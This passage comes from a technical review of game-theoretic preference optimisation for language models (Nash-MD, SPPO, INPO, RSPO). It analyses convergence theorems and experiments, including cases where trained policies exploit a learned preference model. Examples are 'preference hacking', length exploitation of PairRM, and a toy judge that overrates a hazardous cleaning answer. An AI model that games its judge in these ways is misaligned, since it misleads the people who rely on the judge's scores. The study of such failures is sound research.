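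Suppose the reference is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) instead. With β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium is about (0.475, 0.352, 0.173), with an exploitability of 0.050 in the original game. Lowering β to 0.02 moves the equilibrium to about (0.344, 0.370, 0.286) and reduces its exploitability to 0.010. When the same reference served as a fixed opponent, weakening the penalty instead raised exploitability from 0.076 to 0.134. The results differ because the penalty keeps the policy from reaching the original game's equilibrium in self-play, but an exploitable best response when the opponent is fixed.

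The convergence theorem starts from a bound on one update. Writing π_β for the penalised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π_β ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The mixture shrinks the distance by a fraction ηβ, and the response adds an error of at most 2η². At η = 3 that error is 18 nats, so the theorem promises nothing about the example above. It takes smaller steps over time, η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), and then

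KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1))

With β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. With β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, it takes about 12.5 million. These are worst-case figures, and the example converged much faster. But the guarantee weakens rapidly as a smaller β moves the penalised equilibrium closer to the original one.

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game starts from the same mixture but responds to π_t instead of π_mix. In the example, its first update gives a divergence of 0.080, compared with 0.075 for Nash-MD, so the penalty explains most of the improvement over plain multiplicative weights. The main advantage of Nash-MD is that its proven bound doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. Munos and colleagues note that the guaranteed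 speed of MTPO, a closely related method, does depend on that probability.

Nobody can compute the mixture over all possible texts, so practical versions mix the two networks' predictions one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Suppose both policies start a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often and agree on what follows "Yes". After "No", one policy continues with a reason 90% of the time and an apology 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses raises the probability of "Yes" to 62.5%, because the policies agree on what follows it, while mixing token by token leaves it at 50%.

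The practical version also sets the mixture weight separately from the step size. A weight of zero gives pure self-play, and a weight of one gives a best response to the reference policy. In the theorem, the weight ηβ shrinks to zero as training continues. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with a constant weight m, training can settle only at a policy that is a penalised best response to its own mixture with the reference. That mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, β/(1 − m), but the trained policy is generally not an equilibrium.

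### SPPO, online IPO and INPO

SPPO uses multiplicative weights without a fixed reference policy. In each round it samples K responses per prompt from the current policy and estimates each one's win rate by comparing it with the others. It then fits the next policy by minimising a squared loss:

loss = (log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (estimated P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))²

This loss replaces the exact update's log Z_t with η/2. In the first update of the example, log Z_t is 1.508 and η/2 is 1.5, so the approximation is good. It gets worse with larger steps. With η = 30, the target probabilities for the three responses would add up to 2.1, so no policy could match all of them.

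SPPO's loss treats each response separately. If a prompt has just one pair, the loss pushes the winner's log probability up by η/2 and the loser's down by η/2. SPPO therefore avoids the weakness of DPO and IPO, whose losses control only the ratio of the two probabilities. But it needs a better estimate of each response's win rate, which takes on the order of K² comparisons per prompt. Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can represent each update exactly, and it covers only the average of the policies, not the latest one, which can cycle.

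In online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues apply the IPO loss to pairs of responses sampled from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, and a preference model judges each pair. If training converges, the policy is a penalised best response to itself, which makes it the penalised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in the penalised game. The proof doesn't show that training converges to the equilibrium.

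DPO with fresh samples does not have this property. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 88% of the time. DPO shifts the log odds between them by 2/β, which is the score gap divided by the penalty weight β. At the equilibrium, the shift is only 0.38/β, which is the difference in win rates divided by β. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the two resting points are the same only if people have no preference. They also propose IPO-MD, which samples both responses from the geometric mixture and has the same resting point as the practical version of Nash-MD.

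Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) performs ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game through a loss like IPO's. With π_mix defined as in Nash-MD, it minimises

(log(π(y_w) / π_mix(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_mix(y_l)) − η/2)²

where y_w won the comparison and y_l lost. If η = 1/β, the mixture is simply the reference policy and the formula becomes the IPO loss on fresh samples. Each round would then fit a complete penalised best response to the previous policy. Smaller values of η keep the next policy close to the current one as well.

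INPO needs only the winner of each pair. Because the developer samples both responses from the current policy, the result of comparing them is an unbiased estimate of a response's win rate against that policy, and the noise in this estimate adds a constant to the expected loss. The developer also never samples from the mixture, because the loss uses only the mixture's log probabilities for the two responses, and the normalising sum cancels.

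*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* proves a bound of 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) on the KL divergence for the latest policy. The proof assumes that no response's log probability moves more than B nats from the reference. The constant C depends on B and equals 1 if B is at most 1/β. Exact updates satisfy this automatically, since each one averages the log ratio so far with a win rate divided by β. The assumption matters for a trained network, which fits each update only approximately and may change the probabilities of unsampled responses. Even with C = 1, the bound is four times looser than Nash-MD's, a minor drawback given that the loss is much easier to implement.

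### Moving the reference

Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO all aim for the penalised equilibrium. Magnetic Preference Optimization aims for the equilibrium of the original game by solving a series of penalised games, where the equilibrium of each game becomes the reference policy for the next. Wang and colleagues prove that each new equilibrium is closer than the last, in KL divergence, to the nearest equilibrium of the original game, and that the series converges to an equilibrium of that game.

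In the three-group example with β = 0.1 and a first reference of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the first equilibrium is the (0.475, 0.352, 0.173) found above. Using that equilibrium as the next reference gives a second equilibrium of about (0.337, 0.447, 0.217). The divergence from the uniform policy falls from 0.145 to 0.082 and then to 0.043, and exploitability falls from 0.067 to 0.050 and then to 0.020. The penalty stays at full strength in every game, so no single game is hard to solve.

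Within each game, the method converges linearly, with each update multiplying the remaining divergence by at most 1/(1 + ηβ). The step size η can be at most β/L², where L measures how strongly the win rates respond to changes in the policy. With β = 0.1, L = 1 and the largest allowed step size, each update removes about 1% of the remaining divergence, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 updates. The theorem gives no rate for the series of games as a whole.

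Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm departs from this scheme. It freezes a copy of the policy, uses it as both reference and opponent for a fixed number of steps, and then replaces it with the current policy. Each block of training approaches a penalised best response to the frozen copy, not an equilibrium. Because the copy is also the reference, this best response is the multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 1/β. Stopping a block early amounts to a smaller step of the same kind. Exact training by this schedule would therefore circle on the three-group cycle, as in the table, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it. The circling may matter little over the three or four rounds that Wang and colleagues ran.

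In safety experiments with a 2-billion-parameter policy, moving the reference worked significantly better than keeping it fixed, which the paper takes as support for the theory. But moving the reference also lets the policy drift further from its starting point, as a weaker penalty with a fixed reference would, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the extra drift or from the effect the theory describes.

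### Faster convergence and the number of comparisons

More recently, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the latest policy can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty under optimistic multiplicative weights. This update replaces the current win rate in the exponent with a forecast, twice the current win rate minus the previous one. Because the forecast accounts for the rotation, the policy spirals inwards. Near the equilibrium of the three-group cycle, with a step size of 3, the KL divergence shrinks by about 9% per update. The theorem guarantees linear convergence after an initial period, at a speed that depends on the game. The proof also tracks how good responses recover from exponentially small probabilities, which matters for language models because a good response may start out very rare.

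The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. Such an equilibrium can exist only if every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. The three-group cycle meets this condition, but the game among D, E and F doesn't, because its equilibrium puts all its probability on E. A language model can produce gibberish, which a sensible policy would beat nearly every time, so the condition can hold only if the game is restricted to reasonable answers.

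These results assume that the algorithm knows each response's exact win rate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, studies players who observe only the payoff of the action they took. It proves last-iterate convergence, meaning that the players' latest strategies approach equilibrium, at a rate of about T^(−1/4) after T rounds in a broad class of games. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times at a rate of 1/√T. An earlier result for games given by a payoff table had a rate of T^(−1/8), which requires 256 times as many rounds to halve the error.

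A developer with a fixed dataset is limited instead by the number of comparisons, n. Earlier analyses for penalised games had an error of order 1/√n and relied on pessimism, which lowers the estimated payoff of poorly covered responses. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove that a simpler method has an error of order 1/n. The method fits the preference probabilities by least squares, then solves the penalised game defined by the fitted probabilities. Halving the error then takes twice the data instead of four times as much.

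The KL penalty makes the faster rate possible. Suppose the estimated win rates against a fixed opponent are wrong by at most ε. The log probabilities of the penalised best response depend on win rates divided by β, so they are off by about ε/β. The KL divergence between the estimated and true best responses is then at most (ε/β)²/2, and the payoff lost is β times that, or ε²/(2β). For an error of two percentage points and β = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.002. Without a penalty, picking the response with the highest estimated win rate could lose up to 0.04. Lowering β to 0.008 raises the penalised bound to 0.025, which removes most of the benefit. The full proof extends this argument to the equilibrium.

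Solving the estimated game exactly is impractical for a language model, so Zhang, Chen and Jiang also analyse a self-play version. After T updates, its latest policy has the same statistical error plus an optimisation error of order 1/√T. Both results require a model class that contains the true preferences. The data must also cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every potential opponent, because it's impossible to learn from a dataset without strong opponents that those opponents would win.

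Lee and colleagues let the learner collect comparisons as it trains. In each round, it refits a preference model of the GPM form and plays the model's penalised equilibrium. They prove that, for any strongly convex penalty, including KL, the total exploitability over T rounds, measured in the penalised game, grows no faster than about (log T)². The average per round therefore falls almost as fast as 1/T. But the bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of features that describe a response. With 1,000 features, that factor is a trillion, so the theorem is a better guide to the eventual rate than to how many comparisons a developer needs.

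### Whose preferences the equilibrium reflects

Every one of these theorems concerns the preference function supplied to the algorithm, not the people behind it. If that function is wrong by at most ε on every relevant pair of responses, then

exploitability under people's preferences ≤ exploitability under the supplied function + ε

More self-play can shrink the first term on the right, the measured exploitability, but not ε, the preference model's error. If the preference model is off by five percentage points, reducing the measured exploitability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the guarantee only from 0.060 to 0.051. The error that matters is on pairs that compare the final policy's responses with those of its strongest opponent.

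Calandriello and colleagues used a trained preference model to supply the preference probabilities in their experiments, and the INPO experiments used evaluation models instead of human labels. A faster algorithm reaches the equilibrium of such a model sooner, whether or not the model matches human preferences. The theorems on how many samples are needed account for a limited number of noisy labels, but they assume that the labels are noisy measurements of the true preferences. If a judge consistently favours long answers, more of its labels bring the policy closer to the equilibrium of a game in which long answers win.

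## Experiments that changed the opponent

Testing whether training fits a policy to its opponent requires varying the opponent and keeping everything else the same. Munos and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with small language models that summarised Reddit posts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, still cites one of their results, a 59.8% win rate for a Nash-MD policy over a policy trained on a reward model.

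### One preference model, several opponents

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. They then trained twelve policies with the preference model and a baseline policy with the reward model, using ordinary reinforcement learning for the baseline. All thirteen policies started from the same supervised model, a T5X network with 770 million parameters that also served as the reference policy, and trained for 10,000 steps.

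At each step, the policy wrote one summary, its opponent wrote another, and the preference model compared them. One policy always faced the reference policy, and another faced itself. Six faced the token-by-token mixture that Nash-MD uses, each with a constant weight between 0.125 and 0.75 on the reference policy. The remaining four came from two runs against a running average of past weights. The team kept both the final policy and the averaged one from each run.

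Munos and colleagues then compared every pair of policies twice. For each pair of policies, the training preference model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a 95% sampling error of at most 3.2 percentage points. PaLM 2 Large, which was not used in training, judged 2,000 pairs, with an error of at most 2.3 points. The table shows win rates in percent for the eight policies that differ only in the weight on the reference.

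| Weight on the reference in the opponent | Over the reference, training model | Over the reference, PaLM 2 | Over the baseline, training model | Over the baseline, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.1 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 75.2 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 45.0 | 43.6 |
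| 0.75 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 (reference only) | 93.3 | 94.3 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, the policy trained only against the reference beats the reference 94.3% of the time. However, the self-play policy beats this fixed-opponent policy 78.9% of the time, and the policy with a mixture weight of 0.125 beats it 83.7% of the time.

### "Preference hacking"

Munos and colleagues suggest that the fixed-opponent policy may show "preference hacking", meaning that it adapted too closely to the preference model by overfitting to the reference policy. In the same passage, they say the policy was trained to beat self-play and scored 94% against it. This must be a slip, because their list of models defines the policy as a best response to the reference, and their table gives 94.3% as its win rate against the reference. It won only 21.1% of the time against self-play.

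The fixed-opponent policy has the lowest win rate over the reference of all 13 trained policies, under both judges. This weakens the explanation that it overfitted to the reference, since overfitting should have made it unusually good at beating the reference. The self-play policy's win rate over the reference is 4.0 points higher under PaLM 2 and 4.8 points higher under the training model, and both gaps are more than five times their standard error. The training model's result matters more here because the fixed-opponent policy was trained against that judge.

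Two more ordinary explanations fit at least as well, though both are inferences from the tables and not findings of the paper. One is saturation, since nearly every summary beats an opponent this weak. The other is that the KL penalty was too strong for this opponent. Munos and colleagues used the same penalty weight, β = 0.008, for all 12 policies and say they did not tune the methods separately.

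An exact best response has the highest penalised win rate of any policy. If the fixed-opponent policy were an exact best response, the self-play policy could beat the reference 4.8 points more often only if it had moved at least 0.048 / 0.008 = 6 nats further from the reference than the fixed-opponent policy had. The tables give no KL divergences, so readers can't check this. If the true difference was smaller than 6 nats, the fixed-opponent policy had not reached its optimum after 10,000 steps.

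The tables do contain some evidence of fitting to an opponent, but in a different policy. As measured by the training model, the policy with a mixture weight of 0.75 beats the reference 96.7% of the time, and one of the policies trained against a running average beats it 96.5% of the time. Yet the self-play policy beats the mixture policy 81.5% of the time and the running-average policy only 58.2%. Training mostly against the reference seems to have produced a policy that does well against the reference but much worse against a stronger opponent.

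The PaLM 2 results show a weaker version of the same pattern. The two policies beat the reference 96.5% and 97.0% of the time, and self-play beats them 69.0% and 55.5% of the time. This comparison is only suggestive because the pair was chosen after the fact from a large table. The pattern could also come from differences in consistency. A policy that writes a few terrible summaries and many excellent ones could lose to the reference as often as a uniformly decent policy does, and still be competitive with self-play.

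### The same policies under another judge

Evaluating the same two policies with a different judge shows whether a policy's success depends on the preference model used to train it. The fixed-opponent and self-play policies behave very differently in this test.

The fixed-opponent policy beats the baseline 16.7% of the time under the training model and 14.8% under PaLM 2. The difference is within sampling error, so the policy's weakness is not specific to one judge. The self-play policy's win rate over the baseline drops from 74.1% under the training model to 48.9%, roughly a tie, under PaLM 2. This drop is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

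Some of that fall reflects the self-play policy's advantage when the preference model is the judge. The policy was trained on that model for 10,000 steps, while the baseline was trained on a separate reward model. All 12 policies trained on the preference model do better against the baseline when that model is the judge. The baseline might have had the advantage if the reward model had judged the same summaries, but neither table uses it as a judge.

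Exploitation of the preference model would produce this pattern. The drop is between 16 and 25 points for self-play and for mixture weights up to 0.5, but between 1 and 6 points for the three policies whose opponents were mostly or entirely the reference. Those three were probably optimised less effectively against the preference model, so their win rates fell less when the judge changed. Noise in PaLM 2's verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because it would pull every win rate towards 50%, and the baseline's win rate over the fixed-opponent policy rises slightly, from 83.3% to 85.2%.

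Munos and colleagues describe PaLM 2 as a stand-in for human preferences, but it is another language model with its own preferences. The fall shows only that the two judges disagree about these summaries, not whether people would agree with PaLM 2.

The label on the training model's table raises a further difficulty. It describes the entries as regularised preferences, which would mean

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

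and not plain win rates. If so, part of the difference between the tables could come from the penalty terms. But they can't account for the self-play result. To turn 48.9% into 74.1%, the baseline would have to lie 0.252 / 0.008, or about 31 nats, further from the reference than the self-play policy does. The penalty alone would then hold the baseline's own entry against the reference to at most 0.75, and the table has 0.975.

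The entries are probably plain win rates despite the label, for two reasons. First, the paper computes their sampling errors with a method for counts of wins. Second, a regularised preference over the reference cannot exceed β log Z, the value of the penalised objective at its optimum. For any preference model that stays consistent when the responses are swapped, β log Z is at most about 1 + β log β, which is 0.961 for β = 0.008. Twelve of the 13 trained policies have entries above 0.961.

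*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses of preference games assume a fixed and known game. The two tables show that this assumption can matter a lot, since self-play appears to improve greatly on the reward-model baseline under the training model but not at all under PaLM 2.

### The same task with separate tuning

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues ran another summarisation study with the same model sizes and PaLM 2 judge, but tuned each method separately. Their online IPO has the same expected update direction as self-play, while IPO-MD samples from the mixture of the current policy and the reference, so comparing the two methods is another way to compare self-play with training against a mixed opponent.

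The team again trained the preference model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, but trained the policies on articles from a different dataset, XSum. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 2,000. They tried five penalty weights for each method and two mixture weights for the methods that used a mixture. PaLM 2 compared every checkpoint with a fixed baseline trained on a reward model. The team chose the settings of the checkpoint with the highest win rate, then retrained each method with three random seeds. For every two methods, they compared all nine pairings of seeds, using 2,000 new prompts for each comparison.

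Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5% of comparisons. The standard deviation across the pairings was 2.4 points, so the two were indistinguishable. Each won about 60% of its comparisons against online DPO and against SLiC, and slightly more against Nash-MD. Against the baseline, online IPO won 79.1% and IPO-MD won 77.8%.

The mixed opponent's advantage over self-play thus disappeared. In the 2023 experiment, the policy with a mixture weight of 0.125 had beaten the self-play policy 59.2% of the time according to PaLM 2. But policies with weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 had won only 50.4%, 54.5% and 49.9% of the time against self-play, which already gave reason to doubt the advantage. The weight alone is unlikely to explain this uneven pattern, so differences between training runs probably contributed. The 2023 tables contain only one run per setting, which is too few to measure such differences.

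The training method mattered as much here as the choice of opponent had in 2023. IPO-MD beat Nash-MD 60.8% of the time, although the two methods have the same fixed point for a given penalty and both did best with a mixture weight of 0.125. Their tuned settings differed in other ways, including the penalty weight, which was 1.0 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD.

Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are more robust and closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. The results support this only in that neither clearly lost to any policy it was compared with. The team used the same judge for all selection and final comparisons. The baseline also had a disadvantage, because the team chose it for its win rate over the reference after 10,000 steps and then chose every other policy for its ability to beat that baseline. New seeds and prompts remove most of the luck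 from this selection, but the other policies were still chosen to beat one fixed opponent.

There is also a reason to doubt that the online IPO policy is near the equilibrium its theory describes. It did best with β = 1. At the penalised equilibrium for that value, each response's probability is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)) / Z

The win rate in the exponent is at most 1 and Z is at least 1, so the policy is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference policy to give any particular response. Its win rate over any opponent is therefore at most 2.7 times the reference policy's. The policy could beat the baseline 79.1% of the time only if the reference policy did so at least 29% of the time. In the 2023 experiment, the reference policy won 1% of the time against a baseline with the same penalty weight.

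The prompts differed between the two experiments, so this is only an inference. If it is right, either the code scales log probabilities differently from the formula, for instance by averaging them over tokens, or training ended far from the equilibrium. In either case, the good results would come from the training procedure as the team ran it, and the theorem about the equilibrium would not explain them.

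Calandriello and colleagues also compared the online methods with versions that train on a fixed dataset. The online version did much better for both IPO and DPO. Fresh samples seem to help for reasons other than the game, because DPO improved even though they don't make the equilibrium its resting point. Taken alone, the IPO result would look like evidence for self-play, since offline IPO trains against whichever policies wrote the dataset. The team adds that its setup strongly favours online methods, because the starting policy can already write good summaries.

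### Control tasks with known preferences

In all these summarisation experiments, a learned model supplies the preferences, so it can be hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the choice of opponent or from an error in that model. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the algorithm query the true preference function. Its experiments use simple choice tasks and simulated robots, and it leaves language models to future work.

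Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, is similar to SPPO. The reward for each attempt at a task is its win rate against a queue of recent attempts by the same policy, usually 10 to 100. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises this reward. For comparison, Swamy and colleagues also trained policies on a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they kept updating with recent attempts.

The simplest task is a choice among three options with cyclic preferences, structured like the cycle among the three groups but with groups of various sizes. At equilibrium, the probability of each option equals the share of people whose only firm preference is between the other two. SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million training steps, matched these proportions almost exactly. The reward-model policy usually ended up choosing a single option, far from the equilibrium.

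A second task with cyclic preferences shows why the average matters in this result. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and each end position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. Within a slice, positions further from the centre win. During training, the robot's end position kept sweeping around a full circle, so the latest policy did not settle, just as multiplicative weights did not settle on the three-group cycle. Over the whole of training, though, the end positions were spread around the circle, as they must be at an equilibrium because the preferences are symmetric.

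Swamy and colleagues then used standard robot-control tasks in which a true reward decides every comparison. A reward model should have the advantage here because its central assumption is correct, but SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. When they randomly flipped some of the preference labels, SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They attribute the worse results to the lack of a learned model that would average out the noise, and suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

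SPO did better on a task that limited how much reward the policy could collect in the last quarter of each attempt. It learned to collect freely early on and then hold back, which the reward-model policy often failed to do. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it may appear, because the reward model scored each moment separately and added up the scores, which gave it no good way to represent a limit that applies only near the end.

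These experiments support the claim that self-play can find an equilibrium, at least on average over training, when the preferences are right. They don't test what happens when a learned judge is wrong, and none of them trains a policy against a fixed opponent. Performance did fall consistently when Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training, which is relevant to the exploitation of a fixed proxy.

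### Larger models and trained opponents

Later experiments use larger language models, but many measure success against a single opponent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their 8-billion-parameter policies against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. A higher win rate there can't by itself show whether a policy is better overall or just happens to do well against GPT-4-turbo.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses self-play on mathematics problems with Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and changes the judge instead of the opponent. During training, a model from the same family judges the answers. Afterwards, judges from the Llama and Gemma families assess the policy, and a program compares its final answers with the known solutions. Unlike PaLM 2's assessments of summaries, the program's comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it works only for problems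 with one correct final answer.

Even a large table of win rates gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the strongest possible opponent may not be in it. Among the 2023 policies, as judged by PaLM 2, the baseline beats the fixed-opponent policy 85.2% of the time, so that policy's exploitability is at least 0.352. The bound for the self-play policy is 0.092. The policy with a mixture weight of 0.125 loses to none of the others, so its bound is zero, but no one had trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

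Researchers who study games do train such opponents. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact exploitability for two small poker games. For larger games, where exact computation is impossible, it freezes the policy at each evaluation checkpoint and trains a new opponent against it for 10,000 updates. It also reports matches between finished policies as a separate, complementary measure.

The same procedure would work for a language model, but its result depends on how well the new opponent learns. The 2023 experiment happens to include an example, because its fixed-opponent policy was trained for 10,000 steps against the frozen reference policy. Under the training preference model, this policy beats the reference 93.3% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.433 for the reference policy's exploitability. That estimate is too low, because the policy with a mixture weight of 0.125 beats the reference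 98.6% of the time, which puts the true value at 0.486 or higher, approximately.

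## Self-play against a flawed preference model

Training a new opponent can show whether a policy is at equilibrium under a given preference model, but not whether that model is accurate. Suppose a preference model matches human judgments of answers A and B to the carpet question but badly overrates C, the fourteen-step list with the chlorine bleach.

| Comparison | Win rate, people | Win rate, preference model |
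|---|---|---|
| B over A | 88% | 88% |
| C over A | 10% | 90% |
| C over B | 5% | 60% |

Under the preference model, C beats both other responses, so always giving C is the only equilibrium, and its measured exploitability is zero. But people prefer B to C 95% of the time, so its true exploitability is 0.45.

Self-play passes through much better policies on the way there. Suppose the reference policy outputs B with probability 0.2, C with probability 0.0001 and A otherwise, and each round applies the multiplicative-weights update with η = 3.

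| Rounds | Probability of B | Probability of C | Win rate over the reference, model | Win rate over the reference, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0001 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.001 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 15 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| 25 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| 40 | 0.019 | 0.981 | 83.9% | 10.3% |

In the first rounds the policy moves from A to B, which both the preference model and people rate as an improvement. C is still too rare to matter, but once A has disappeared, the odds of C relative to B grow by about 35% a round. A developer who watched only the preference model's outputs would see slow, steady progress throughout.

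A KL penalty can prevent the collapse if its weight is right. With β = 0.05, the penalised equilibrium gives C only 0.4% of the time and has a true exploitability of 0.002. With β = 0.01, it gives C 92% of the time and exploitability rises to 0.41. A heavier penalty, β = 0.1, also keeps C rare but leaves A with a probability of 8%, and exploitability is 0.03. C overtakes B when β drops below about 0.013. That threshold depends on how rare C is under the reference policy and how much the preference model overrates it, and the developer doesn't know the second.

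Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, illustrate the same danger with a game in which the players choose numbers. One player picks y to raise the following quantity and the other picks y′ to lower it:

f(y, y′) = (α/2)y′² + (y′ − 1)(y − 1) − (α/2)y²

In the true game α is 2, and the equilibrium is y = −0.2, y′ = 0.6. In the learned game α is 1, which moves the equilibrium to y = 0, y′ = 1. Self-play without a penalty moves towards the learned equilibrium, while a well-tuned penalty keeps the players near the true one. The example assumes that the starting point and the learned equilibrium lie on opposite sides of the true one, so pulling the players back towards the start also pulls them towards the true equilibrium. If the learned equilibrium lay between the start and the true one, the same penalty would pull the players further from the true equilibrium.

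### SPPO over nine iterations

SPPO has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, so it is a good test for this kind of decline. Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into three portions, one per iteration. PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, supplied all the preferences. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and training used the ones that PairRM ranked highest and lowest. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over the three iterations. When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8%.

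SPPO's convergence theorem calls for a small step size, but Wu and colleagues set the step size η to 1,000 in these runs. A response with an estimated win rate of 60% then has a target log probability 100 nats above its current one, and no policy can raise the log probabilities of all its winning responses by that much. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training determined how far each iteration moved the policy.

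Tang and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with SPPO's default settings and continued to nine iterations.

| Iteration | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4% | 27.4% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5% | 30.2% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 30.1% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
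| 7 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The corrected win rate peaks at the third iteration and the raw win rate at the sixth. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a raw win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. The changes between the third and sixth iterations could therefore be noise. The later drop in the corrected rate is less likely to be noise, although it comes from a single run.

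Tang and colleagues hypothesise that the policy overoptimised PairRM. Testing this would require comparing PairRM's judgements of all nine policies with GPT-4 Turbo's, but the paper reports PairRM's judgements only for policies from the third iteration. If PairRM preferred the ninth policy to the third while GPT-4 Turbo preferred the third, the two judges would disagree as they do in the carpet example. If PairRM also preferred the third policy, the fault would lie in the training. The second possibility deserves consideration because the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that optimisation dynamics alone can make a self-trained model regress, even when the reward is sound. Prompt reuse is another possible cause. The prompts were split into three portions and each iteration used one, so the run must have started reusing them in the fourth iteration, which is also when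 the corrected win rate begins to slip.

The evidence of exploitation is stronger for IPO, which Wu and colleagues trained with the same prompts and the same PairRM judge. PairRM preferred each new IPO policy to the one before, but the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while the average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. PairRM also preferred the final IPO policy to the final SPPO policy, although the SPPO policy scored 8.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited a preference for length in PairRM. IPO's finite target could not prevent such exploitation, because it limits how strongly each comparison can push the policy, but a biased judge pushes the policy in the same direction over many comparisons.

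The pattern is similar on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored against known answers rather than by a judge. IPO's accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.5% over the three iterations. Iterative DPO's fell from 40.3% to 32.3%, although PairRM preferred its later policies too. SPPO's stayed between 42.7% and 44.4%. PairRM was not judging mathematics, so these declines show harm from the training more than errors in PairRM's judgments.

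Wu and colleagues deny that SPPO overoptimised PairRM. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from each policy and used PairRM to select the best, which raised the corrected win rate by 5.3 points for the original Mistral model and 3.6 points for the third SPPO policy. PairRM could evidently still distinguish better responses from worse ones in the third policy's output. But best-of-16 sampling adds only 1.8 nats of optimisation, and they tested no policy after the third iteration, which was the peak of the longer run. A policy on the rising part of one of Gao's curves would also pass this test.

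### Adding a penalty

RSPO (Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization) adds a term λ · R(π, π_ref) to the SPPO loss, where R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference policy. The usual choice is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Forward KL swaps the two policies and penalises the trained policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference gives. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio π/π_ref rather than its logarithm, so it penalises responses that are rare under the reference much more heavily. A policy that always gave response C, which has a reference probability of 0.0001, would have a reverse KL of 9.2 and a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000.

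The table compares the penalties on Mistral. The unpenalised row uses Wu and colleagues' published results. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlap, so a lower value means more variety.

| Penalty | Corrected win rate, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Self-BLEU, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |
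| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |

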